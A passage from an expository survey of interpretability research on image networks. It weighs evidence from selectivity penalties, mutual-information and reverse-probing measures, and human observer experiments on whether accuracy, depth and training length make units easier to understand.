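Evidence on longer training is mixed. Dreyer and colleagues compared two published ResNet50s and found that the more extensively trained one, which is also more accurate, had clearer units. But when they trained their own networks for 400 passes through the data instead of 100, clarity fell slightly, and they suggest the networks may have begun to memorise the small dataset. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, cites an observation that units that respond to one thing tend to become polysemantic as training continues, possibly because this stores information more efficiently.

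### Penalizing and rewarding class selectivity

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the network or its training and then looked at the units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, worked in the reverse direction. They changed a property of the units and looked at accuracy. The property was class selectivity, or how much more strongly a unit responds to one class of images than to the others. For each unit, they computed

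SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class, μ_rest is its average for all the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

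During training, a network adjusts its weights to minimize an error called the loss. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted α times the network's average selectivity from the loss, so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalizes them. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

Penalizing selectivity often did not reduce accuracy. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, α = −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, ResNet20 could lose more than half its selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and removing almost all of it lowered accuracy by about two points. For a network similar to VGG16, a tenfold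 reduction in selectivity lowered accuracy by about one point.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward lowered it significantly, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%.

As in the rotation experiment, a network could rotate its representation to satisfy the penalty. This would make single units less selective but keep the same selectivity in other directions. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the directions with the highest possible selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in the representation as a whole.

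Class selectivity is not the same as interpretability, so these results count less heavily against the 2017 claim about accuracy than they otherwise would. A unit that responds to red things is easy to recognise, but its selectivity is close to 0 if red appears equally often on cars, birds and flowers. A unit may also respond to a mixture of wool, mud and fence posts that nobody has a word for, and have an index near 1 because the mixture occurs only in photographs of sheep. The index is based on the classes the network has to tell apart, while network dissection uses a separate list of objects, parts, textures and colours. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that a unit carrying some information about many classes gets a low index.

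In their experiments, ordinary training already gave the networks at least as much class selectivity as accuracy required, and adding more harmed accuracy. This contradicts one intuitive reason for expecting accurate networks to have interpretable units, which is that a network classifies well because it has developed a dedicated unit for each class and would classify even better with more of them.

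### The missing depth experiment

To test the effect of depth in the same way, a researcher would vary the number of layers, keep the width, data and training fixed, and score each network's interpretability. A brief search of the literature found no such study, though one may exist.

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) examines how representations change with width and depth, but it compares them with one another and does not test them against human concepts. Dreyer and colleagues scored already trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers, and reported more polysemantic units in ResNet18 and more redundant ones in ResNet101. They attribute both results to the number of units per layer, which is four times as high in the last layers of the two deeper networks as in those of ResNet18.

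Differences in width can easily hide the effect of depth. The wide AlexNets, for example, have no fully connected layers, which leaves them with six layers of weights instead of the standard AlexNet's eight, yet they have more unique detectors. This doesn't show that removing layers improves interpretability, because the networks also became wider.

A researcher could run a better experiment without much difficulty by training ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 several times each on the same data and counting detectors. These networks consist of the same kind of block and all end in a layer of 2,048 units, so the comparison would separate depth from width. Depth would still be confounded with accuracy, since the deeper versions usually classify better, and stopping their training early to equalise accuracy would introduce a difference in training length.

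## Mutual information between representations and human concepts

Counting concept detectors involves examining a layer one unit at a time, so it misses any concept that the layer spreads over several units. Mutual information measures how much information the whole representation contains about the labels people would give an image. But in its plain form it can never increase from one layer to the next, so researchers have to measure something slightly different to test the claim about depth.

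### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a label Y is the uncertainty about it before we learn anything else:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of label y, and the sum covers all possible labels. The result is in bits. If half the photographs in a collection show dogs and half show cars, the entropy is 1 bit. If 90% show dogs, it is only 0.47 bits, because the guess "dog" is usually right.

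The mutual information between the label and a representation R is the amount by which R reduces that uncertainty:

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where H(Y | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after we see R. Suppose half the photographs show dogs, and R is a single unit that is active for half of them. Of the photographs that activate it, 90% show dogs, and of the rest, 10% do. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits in both cases, so the unit carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the label. The measure is symmetric, so the label also carries 0.53 bits about the unit.

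### Why a later layer cannot contain more information

Let R₁ be the representation at one layer and R₂ the representation at the next. The network computes R₂ from R₁ alone, so anyone who knows R₁ can work out R₂ as well. (In a network with shortcuts between layers, such as ResNet, this holds for the outputs of whole blocks.) Therefore

H(Y | R₁) = H(Y | R₁, R₂) ≤ H(Y | R₂)

because having less to go on cannot reduce the average uncertainty. Subtracting each side from H(Y) gives

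I(Y; R₁) ≥ I(Y; R₂).

The data-processing inequality implies that no layer of any network can contain more information about the labels than the original pixels do.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies the inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. The paper assumes that BERT never produces the same vector for two words in different contexts, which is very likely given how many vectors are possible. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

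The same reasoning applies to images. A layer that represents every photograph differently keeps all the information about the labels, and even an untrained network with random weights may do this. If mutual information were measured perfectly, raw pixels would also get the top score, although a list of pixel values is not an interpretable representation of a dog.

### Information that is easier to extract

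Later layers can still make information easier to use. Suppose a layer has two units, and a photograph shows a dog whenever exactly one of them is active. The two units determine the label, but no linear probe can get all four combinations right. If a unit in the next layer is active when exactly one of those two is, a linear probe on that unit will always be right, even though the mutual information with the label is the same at both layers.

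Estimates of mutual information from real data tend to reflect how easily information can be extracted, not just how much there is. Pimentel and colleagues trained large probes to predict parts of speech from BERT's vectors and from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's vectors should contain at least as much information, since they determine the word. But the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, out of a total entropy of about 3 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these impossible results to limited training data and recommend that researchers focus on defining ease of extraction. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) also warns that the usual definition of probing can lead to paradoxes, and proposes another framework.

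One definition comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They choose a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and replace each entropy with the lowest average loss that any predictor in the set can reach:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Processing can increase usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of an encrypted text, which contains more of it after decryption. A claim that depth adds information about human concepts has to be about usable information, so its truth can depend on the choice of V.

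Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, keep the ordinary definition and treat a probe as an imperfect way to measure it. A probe's average loss, called its cross-entropy, can never be lower than the true remaining uncertainty H(Y | R). So

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

and a better probe gives a higher and more accurate estimate.

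They tested this on a 24-layer speech model, using 76 spoken words as labels. A linear probe's estimate rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The true mutual information cannot have risen, so the rise must come from words becoming easier for a linear probe to separate. A much stronger probe, made by also training all the layers after the one being tested, always gave higher estimates than the linear probe. The peak shrank when they dropped the rarer words, and it did not appear when the labels were 99 speech sounds. The same network can therefore seem to gain or lose information between two layers, depending on the probe and the labels.

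*Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) found that in image networks that learn without labels, representations matched human categories more closely in later layers and as training went on. This result concerns layer position and training time, not the number of layers.

### How reverse probing works

*Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) aims to give a single number for how well a whole representation fits human concepts. Ordinary linear probes give a separate accuracy for each concept, and there is no natural way to combine these accuracies. Most combinations of concepts, such as "red apple", are also too rare to train a probe on.

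They solve this by predicting in the opposite direction. They run a collection of images through a frozen network and take one vector per image from its final layer. An algorithm called K-means then sorts the images into K groups so that images in the same group have vectors close together. (Rotating the layer would not change these distances.) Each image also has a list of concept labels, each marked present or absent. A linear model learns to predict an image's group from its labels on one part of the collection, and the researchers measure its cross-entropy on the rest. The estimate is

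I(group; labels) ≥ H(group) − cross-entropy

which is again a lower bound on the true mutual information. It is high if a person who knew only which concepts an image contains could usually tell which group it belongs to.

This estimate can rise from layer to layer without violating the data-processing inequality. The groups at one layer are not computed from those at the previous layer, and a later layer can bring together images whose vectors were far apart at an earlier one.

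Labeling more than a million images by hand for every concept is impractical, so Laina, Asano and Vedaldi combined ImageNet's 1,000 human labels with about 1,300 more predicted by networks trained on other datasets. The categories are similar to Broden's, but all the labels apply to whole images.

### An example with four groups

Laina and colleagues illustrate the method with shapes that are red or blue and square or round. Suppose there are equal numbers of all four kinds, and the network puts each kind in its own tight cluster. With K = 4, each group has probability 1/4, and the entropy of the groups is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

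Now suppose the linear model gives a group 2 points for each label that fits it and −2 for each that does not. For a red square, the red-square group gets 4 points, the blue-square and red-circle groups get 0, and the blue-circle group gets −4. The model turns points into probabilities by making each one proportional to e raised to the number of points. The correct group gets

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1 + 1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.964

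so the cross-entropy is −log₂ 0.964, or about 0.05 bits, and the estimate is 1.95 bits. With larger weights it approaches the full 2 bits. The table shows the limit for different sets of labels.

| Labels given to the linear model | Cross-entropy | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Shape only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Neither | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The network is the same in all three rows. As in network dissection, the method does not count properties that are missing from the labels.

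Ordinary probes can give a different answer from reverse probing. If one straight line separates red from blue and another separates squares from circles, the colour and shape probes are both 100% accurate. But the two red clusters could instead lie at opposite corners of a square, with the blue clusters at the other two, which is the same pattern as in the example of the two units and the dog. Laina and colleagues put the colour probe's accuracy at 50% here, which lowers the average of the two probes to 75%. Reverse probing still gives 2 bits because each cluster has a consistent description.

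They count this as an advantage, since the network has learned "red square" without learning "red". It is not an advantage for a researcher who wants to find where the network represents colour, perhaps to remove it. That would be much harder with the second arrangement, and the estimate would not show this.

### Why the number of groups must be fixed

With K groups, the mutual information can be at most log₂ K bits. If we merged the red and blue squares in the example into one group and the circles into another, the limit would fall from 2 bits to 1, with no change to the network. Merging groups is a form of processing, so it cannot add information, and splitting them cannot remove any. If every image had its own group, all representations that distinguish every image would have the same mutual information with the labels, so we could not use it to compare them.

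Laina and colleagues therefore used 1,000 groups for every network on ImageNet. They also report a normalized score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. When they varied the number of groups from 500 to 3,000, the ranking of networks stayed mostly the same from 1,000 upwards, but a few networks moved. With more groups, BYOL caught up with the leaders and PCL-v2 fell back.

The score also depends on how the groups are formed. SCAN, which learns its own grouping of the images from the representation of another network, MoCo, scored 73.8, compared with 69.0 for K-means groups. This gap is larger than the differences between the leading networks, so a low score may mean that K-means found poor groups in a good representation.

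### Accuracy and the normalized score

Most networks in the comparison are self-supervised. Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo-v2, train a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image and different vectors to different images. Clustering-based methods, such as SwAV and DeepCluster-v2, group images during training and use the groups in place of labels. Accuracy here means the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe, as each method's developers reported it.

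Over the whole range, Laina and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation between this accuracy and how often the reverse probe picked the right group. MoCo-v1, for example, has an accuracy of 60.6% and a normalized score of 55.9, both far below those of the best networks. But the best networks rank differently on the two measures. The table gives the longest-trained ResNet-50 version of seven leading methods.

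| Method | Linear-probe accuracy | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| OBoW | 73.8% | 71.5 |
| MoCo-v3 | 74.6% | 71.5 |
| BYOL | 74.4% | 70.5 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.2% | 69.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.5% | 69.4 |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 68.8 |
| DINO | 75.3% | 68.7 |

The two most accurate networks have the lowest scores. The rank correlation between accuracy and score across the seven networks is about −0.6, though unrelated rankings would produce one at least that strong about one time in six. The accuracies also differ by less than two points, so the correlation is weak evidence about how accuracy and score are related over a wider range. The results do suggest that linear-probe accuracy is a poor predictor of the score among networks with roughly equal accuracy.

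PCL-v2 is a clearer exception. Its accuracy is only 67.6%, almost eight points below DINO's, but its score of 68.9 is slightly higher than DINO's. PCL-v2 uses clustering during training, and methods that do so generally score higher than others of similar accuracy. This could reflect a bias, since the measure also relies on clustering. Laina and colleagues reply that MoCo-v3 scores near the top without clustering, and that the training methods form their groups differently from K-means, often with 3,000 groups instead of 1,000. These points make a bias less likely but don't rule it out, particularly for PCL-v2, whose score fell relative to the others when K was larger.

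### Longer training

For several methods, the developers published networks after different numbers of passes through the training images.

| Method | Training passes | Linear-probe accuracy | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 200 → 800 | 66.6% → 69.7% | 63.7 → 65.6 |
| MoCo-v2 | 200 → 800 | 67.7% → 71.1% | 64.8 → 69.0 |
| SwAV | 200 → 800 | 73.9% → 75.3% | 69.2 → 68.8 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 400 → 800 | 74.3% → 75.2% | 70.9 → 69.4 |

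Accuracy rose in every case, but the score rose for the contrastive methods and fell for the clustering-based ones. SwAV's fall is small, and its reverse probe picked the right group about equally often at both stages (55.9% and 55.7%), so "no improvement" describes its result better than "decline". DeepCluster-v2's score fell by 1.4 points, far more than the variation between repeated clusterings of the same network (less than 0.1). We don't know how much the score would vary between networks trained from different random starts.

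These comparisons help test the claim about accuracy because the architecture, data and training method stay the same. They show that extra training can improve a network's accuracy without making its groups of images easier to describe. They also suggest that gains in score come early. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 started with lower accuracies and scores and improved on both, while the two methods that were already good at 200 or 400 passes did not improve their scores. The type of method could explain this equally well, since SimCLR and MoCo-v2 are the contrastive ones.

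### How ImageNet affects the score

The networks learned from ImageNet photographs, and the main comparison sorts the same photographs into as many groups as ImageNet has classes. The linear model's inputs include ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the linear-probe accuracy is also for ImageNet. A network that separated the classes perfectly could have exactly one group per class, and the linear model would then only need to match each label to its group. The network would score 100 whether or not it represented any other concept, so better ImageNet classifiers score higher partly because of how the score is calculated.

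Other results in the study suggest how large this effect is. Laina and colleagues trained a linear model to predict an image's ImageNet class from the roughly 1,300 other labels, and it reached 46.8% accuracy and a normalized score of 64.2. So a network that grouped images exactly by ImageNet class would score 100 with the ImageNet labels but only about 64 without them. OBoW scores 71.5 with them and 64.8 without, so by this comparison its groups are about as easy to describe with the other labels as ImageNet's own classes. A ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet labels scores 83.2 in the main comparison, but much of its lead over OBoW probably comes from giving the linear model the same labels the network was trained to predict.

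The circularity affects the ranking of the self-supervised networks less. Without the ImageNet labels, OBoW still ranks first of the six networks tested, followed by DeepCluster-v2, SeLa-v2, SwAV, MoCo-v2 and MoCHi. But the object labels from other datasets overlap with ImageNet's classes, so removing the ImageNet labels leaves some of the dependence.

In a stricter test of four networks, Laina and colleagues formed new groups from Places365 photographs, which have no ImageNet labels. With 1,000 groups, DeepCluster-v2 scored 58.3, SwAV 58.0, SeLa-v2 56.7 and MoCo-v2 54.8. The order on ImageNet is the same except that SeLa-v2 is ahead of SwAV. This is good evidence that the ranking isn't purely due to the ImageNet photographs and labels, although four networks is a small sample and all four were trained on ImageNet.

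The results were less stable on ObjectNet, a difficult test set of object photographs. The researchers kept the groups and linear models from ImageNet, without its labels, and the six networks' scores fell from 59–65 to 25–28. They describe the ranking as roughly unchanged except for OBoW. This holds for how often the linear model picked the right group, with SeLa-v2 first at 20.6% and OBoW last at 12.2%. But by the normalized score, OBoW came first and SeLa-v2 last. Both measures come from the same predictions, so the choice of measure can reverse the result on unfamiliar images.

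### Which concepts explain the groups

To see which kinds of concept matter, Laina and colleagues trained linear models on the ImageNet labels alone and then added one category of labels at a time. The table shows the normalized score with ImageNet labels alone and the change from adding each category.

| Network | ImageNet labels alone | Objects | Scenes | Materials | Textures and colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
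| MoCo-v1 | 47.7 | +2.7 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| MoCo-v2 | 57.4 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| SwAV | 61.9 | +2.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +0.2 |
| OBoW | 64.7 | +2.8 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.7 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

Miscellaneous labels, such as photographic style and the presence of text, added at most 0.2 points. The −0.4 for MoCo-v3 must be an estimation error, because extra labels cannot reduce the true mutual information. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the table therefore mean little.

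MoCo-v1 scores 8.2 points higher with all the labels than with ImageNet's alone, while MoCo-v3 scores only 3.8 points higher. The newer networks' groups are closer to ImageNet classes, and scenes, materials and textures explain less of what those classes leave unexplained. So the newer networks score higher mostly because of ImageNet classes, whereas the count of unique detectors rises with the variety of concepts a network detects.

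The extra labels capture distinctions that ImageNet's labels lack. MoCo-v2 had two groups of images that both fitted the label "French horn", which the linear model could distinguish only when it also had labels for people. Other pairs of groups differed in whether a bird was flying or perched, or whether a photograph showed the inside or outside of a building. ImageNet has only one label per image, so an ordinary ImageNet accuracy test would miss these distinctions.

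### Architecture and depth

Nearly all of these results come from networks with the same ResNet-50 design, so the study is a cleaner test of accuracy than the 2017 comparison but offers almost no comparison between depths.

Vision transformers are the exceptions. MoCo-v3 scored 79.1 with a transformer called ViT-Base and 71.5 with ResNet-50, and DINO scored 81.5 and 68.7 respectively. Accuracy rose by only two or three points in each case, so the scores rose much more than the usual relation with accuracy would suggest. With ViT-Base, DINO went from the lowest score among the leading ResNet-50s to the highest of any self-supervised network in the study. The scores don't measure whether people find a network's features easier to recognise, which has to be tested with human observers.

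Depth probably does not explain the transformers' higher scores. ViT-Base has 12 blocks with several layers in each, so it is hard to say whether it is deeper than ResNet-50. It also combines information across the image differently and has a shorter final vector, with 768 numbers instead of 2,048. The MoCo-v3 transformer was trained for 300 passes over the training data, while the MoCo-v3 ResNet-50 was trained for 1,000.

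Theoretical work has examined depth more directly, but it concerns mutual information between neurons rather than between representations and human concepts. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives a ratio of depth to width at which the mutual information between neurons in a layer peaks in an untrained network. A layer could have a great deal of such information and still match no human concept.

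Reverse probing would be a good way to compare ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 directly, with the same number of groups for each. The images and labels would have to come from outside ImageNet, or the deeper networks could score higher just because they classify ImageNet better.

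## Experiments with human observers

Network dissection and reverse probing can only find concepts on their lists of labels. Researchers can avoid this limit by showing people what a unit responds to and testing whether those people can predict its response to a new image.

### The forced-choice task

A participant sees two photographs in the middle of a screen. Nine images on the right strongly activate one unit, and nine on the left activate it least. The participant has to pick the middle photograph that also activates the unit strongly. For a unit that responds to red, the screen might show a red rug, a red bus and a bowl of tomatoes on the right, snow and sky on the left, and a red barn and a green field in the middle.

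*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this task to test synthetic images generated to activate a unit in GoogLeNet as strongly as possible. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time when they saw synthetic examples and 92% of the time when they saw ordinary photographs. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

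Only ten people took part in that experiment, and they saw 45 of the network's units. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants who knew about neural networks did no better than lay participants. Borowski and colleagues told the lay participants they were seeing the "favorite images" of a computer program. When participants saw a single strongly activating example instead of eighteen strongly and weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 73% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images.

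The researchers deliberately made the task easy to find an upper limit on how much the examples could help. They chose the photographs in the middle from the two extremes of the unit's responses to 50,000 images. Even so, they were often surprised that participants found the right answer. In a later variant, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), 323 crowdsourced participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a different part covered up, and judged which would activate the unit more.

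### Nine networks of different sizes

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the original task in 2023 to compare nine networks, chosen so that they differed in several ways.

| Property | Networks compared |
|---|---|
| Number of adjustable weights | GoogLeNet (6.8 million) up to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of layer | ViT-B, ConvNeXt-B |
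| Amount of training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B (1 million images), CLIP versions of both (400 million) |
| Resistance to small changes designed to fool a network | ResNet-50, Robust ResNet-50 |

For each network, Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units by first choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. Thirty people saw each unit. Over 1,900 crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in all, including those for harder versions of the task. The analysis used the 76,000 responses that passed every quality check. Workers failed the checks if, for example, they missed obvious test questions or finished too quickly.

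With photographs as examples, all nine networks scored about 80%. None scored higher than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the two most modern designs, ViT and ConvNeXt, scored lower. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Networks trained on 400 million images did no better than those trained on one million.

The networks' accuracy on ImageNet varied widely but made no visible difference either. With synthetic examples, the more accurate networks tended to score lower. Researchers had developed the technique for making these images mostly on GoogLeNet, which may have favoured that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings separately for each unit to reduce this problem, but they could not revisit every choice. Robust ResNet-50 scored higher with synthetic examples than every other network except GoogLeNet,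 but its own score was still much higher with photographs.

DenseNet-201 has about nine times as many layers as GoogLeNet, but people found its units no easier to understand, even though a similar DenseNet had more unique detectors in network dissection. The two networks differ in many other ways, which could have cancelled out a benefit of depth. Zimmermann and colleagues also took GoogLeNet's units only from the ends of its blocks, following earlier work, but took the other convolutional networks' units from a wider range of layers. This gave GoogLeNet an advantage if units at the ends of blocks are easier to interpret.

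How small a difference could the experiment have detected? In a pilot study, two networks differed by 10 percentage points, and scores for units within a network had a standard deviation of 15 points. The researchers chose the number of units to detect a gap of that size, which they considered the smallest of practical relevance. But 10 points is a lot when guessing already gives 50%. It is the difference between working out the answer in 60% of trials and in 80%, with a guess in the rest. With 84 units per network and the pilot's standard deviation, the margin of error on a difference between two networks is about

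1.96 × 15 × √(2/84) ≈ 4.5 points

in either direction. The data therefore argue strongly against a large benefit of scale but cannot exclude a small one. They also give little support to the suggestion, made in the paper's abstract, that newer networks have become less interpretable.

A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs in the middle. Performance dropped sharply even in the first of the harder versions, where these photographs came from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. With synthetic examples and a harder choice, participants performed close to chance. Units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably easy to understand in the harder ones.

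Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaced the participants with an automated estimate.

### Choosing the right image by elimination

A participant can sometimes pick the right photograph without knowing what activates the unit. Suppose the nine images on the left all show corn, and so does one of the two photographs in the middle. The other photograph must be the answer, whatever the images on the right have in common. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment had already described this strategy in interviews afterward.

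Colin and colleagues measured how well people score without informative examples. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which contain almost no information about what the unit responds to. People who relied only on those examples should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), and 46 participants scored 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3% to 55.9%).

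The two baselines differ, so equal raw scores would not mean that the networks are equally interpretable. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline from its score in the 2023 study, which reverses the networks' order (fourth column of the table).

| Network | Original score | Score with uninformative examples | Difference | Difference as a share of the room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
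| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 points | 23.0/40.0 = 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 points | 26.4/46.4 = 56.9% |

(Colin and colleagues give the second difference as 27 points, presumably because they started from unrounded scores.)

Subtraction is only one way to correct for a baseline, and it puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. A network with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. Suppose that the strongly activating examples reveal the answer in a fraction k of trials, and that in the rest participants do as well as they would without them. If b is the baseline, the score is

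s = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (s − b)/(1 − b).

The value of k, in the last column of the table, is almost the same for both networks. The reversal is also well within the margin of error. The corrected difference is only 3.4 points, and the margin, which combines the uncertainty in both baselines and both original scores, is more than 5 points.

The control experiment shows that the baseline can differ by 6 points between networks, which is twice the gap between the original scores of ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50. It does not establish that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable of the two. Nobody has measured the baseline for the other seven networks in the 2023 comparison, so small differences in that ranking are weak evidence that one network is more interpretable than another.

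Researchers usually want to know what a unit's activity indicates, so learning only that a unit doesn't respond to corn is of little help. It does help them understand a unit that responds to everything except corn.

### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks with no wrong option that participants could rule out. They tested six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, were supervised. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data so that they can be adapted to many purposes. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions.

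The researchers tested features from a sparse autoencoder trained on each network's final representation, rather than units. To choose comparable features, they took one ImageNet photograph from each of 559 broad categories and found the three features that mattered most to each network's classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network, several times more than in the 2023 study.

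For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it is active. In the pointing task, they then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score, called localizability, depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the one clicked, and let m be the share with a lower value than the heatmap's average. The score is

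- 0.5 × p/m if the click lands below the average, and
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) if it lands above.

If the average is higher than 70% of the pixels, a click on a pixel higher than 85% of them scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click exactly at the average always scores 0.5. The results below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

In the naming task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how closely a description matches small crops of the nine photographs, centred where the feature is most active, as measured with a version of CLIP. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong feature averaged 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as measured with a language model.

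About 440 people took part. The analysis covers roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

| Network | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
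| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on localizability and agreement, so asking people whether they understand a feature can't replace testing whether they do. The ViT-Base version of DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, had the highest reverse-probing score of any self-supervised network.

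Colin and colleagues checked whether technical choices could explain the supervised models' lead. They trained a second sparse autoencoder for each network and kept only the features that appeared in both. Localizability changed by at most 3.3 points, and the supervised models stayed ahead. They also scored the descriptions with six other models in place of CLIP, and ViT-B still ranked above the four foundation models, with SigLIP last.

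ViT-B's lead depended more on how they computed the heatmaps. When they rescored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. DINOv3 scored 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, while ViT-S fell below both, to 69.2. DINOv2 and SigLIP scored poorly with both methods.

The pointing task may also have a baseline problem. Because the researchers picked features that help to classify the photograph, many of these features are probably active on its main object. A participant who learned nothing from the examples could score well by clicking on the main object every time. This score would depend on how often the network's features are active there, so the baseline could again differ between networks. Colin and colleagues exposed the problem in the forced-choice task by using uninformative examples,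 but they report no such test for the pointing task.

Naming the main object also works fairly well in the other task. In one of their examples, "stingray's bulging eyes" scores 0.29 for plausibility and "stingray" alone scores 0.26. The choice of features may also favour supervised models, since they learned from category labels and the test used the features most relevant to categories.

### Capability across the six transformers

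Colin and colleagues then compared each network's interpretability with its performance on three tasks: ImageNet classification, segmentation, and perceptual grouping (judging whether two parts of an image belong to the same object). They also examined several properties of the representations. The table gives the correlations across the six networks.

| Property | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
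|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Perceptual grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity judgements (THINGS dataset) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity judgements (Levels dataset) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine similarity judgements (NIGHTS dataset) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
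| Fine similarity judgements (Levels dataset) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Attention to the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

None of the nine correlations with task performance is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is "orthogonal to task performance". Orthogonality would mean a correlation of zero, and six networks are far too few to show that.

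The usual test of a correlation r between n pairs of values computes

t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²).

For n = 6, significance at the 5% level requires t to exceed 2.78, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.81 in either direction. Even the correlation of −0.77 between segmentation and plausibility is therefore not significant. With the nine networks in the 2023 study, the threshold would be about 0.67.

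A true correlation of −0.5 between accuracy and interpretability would matter in practice, because designers would usually give up some of one to get more of the other. With six networks, the test would detect a correlation of this size only about one time in six. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 29 networks.

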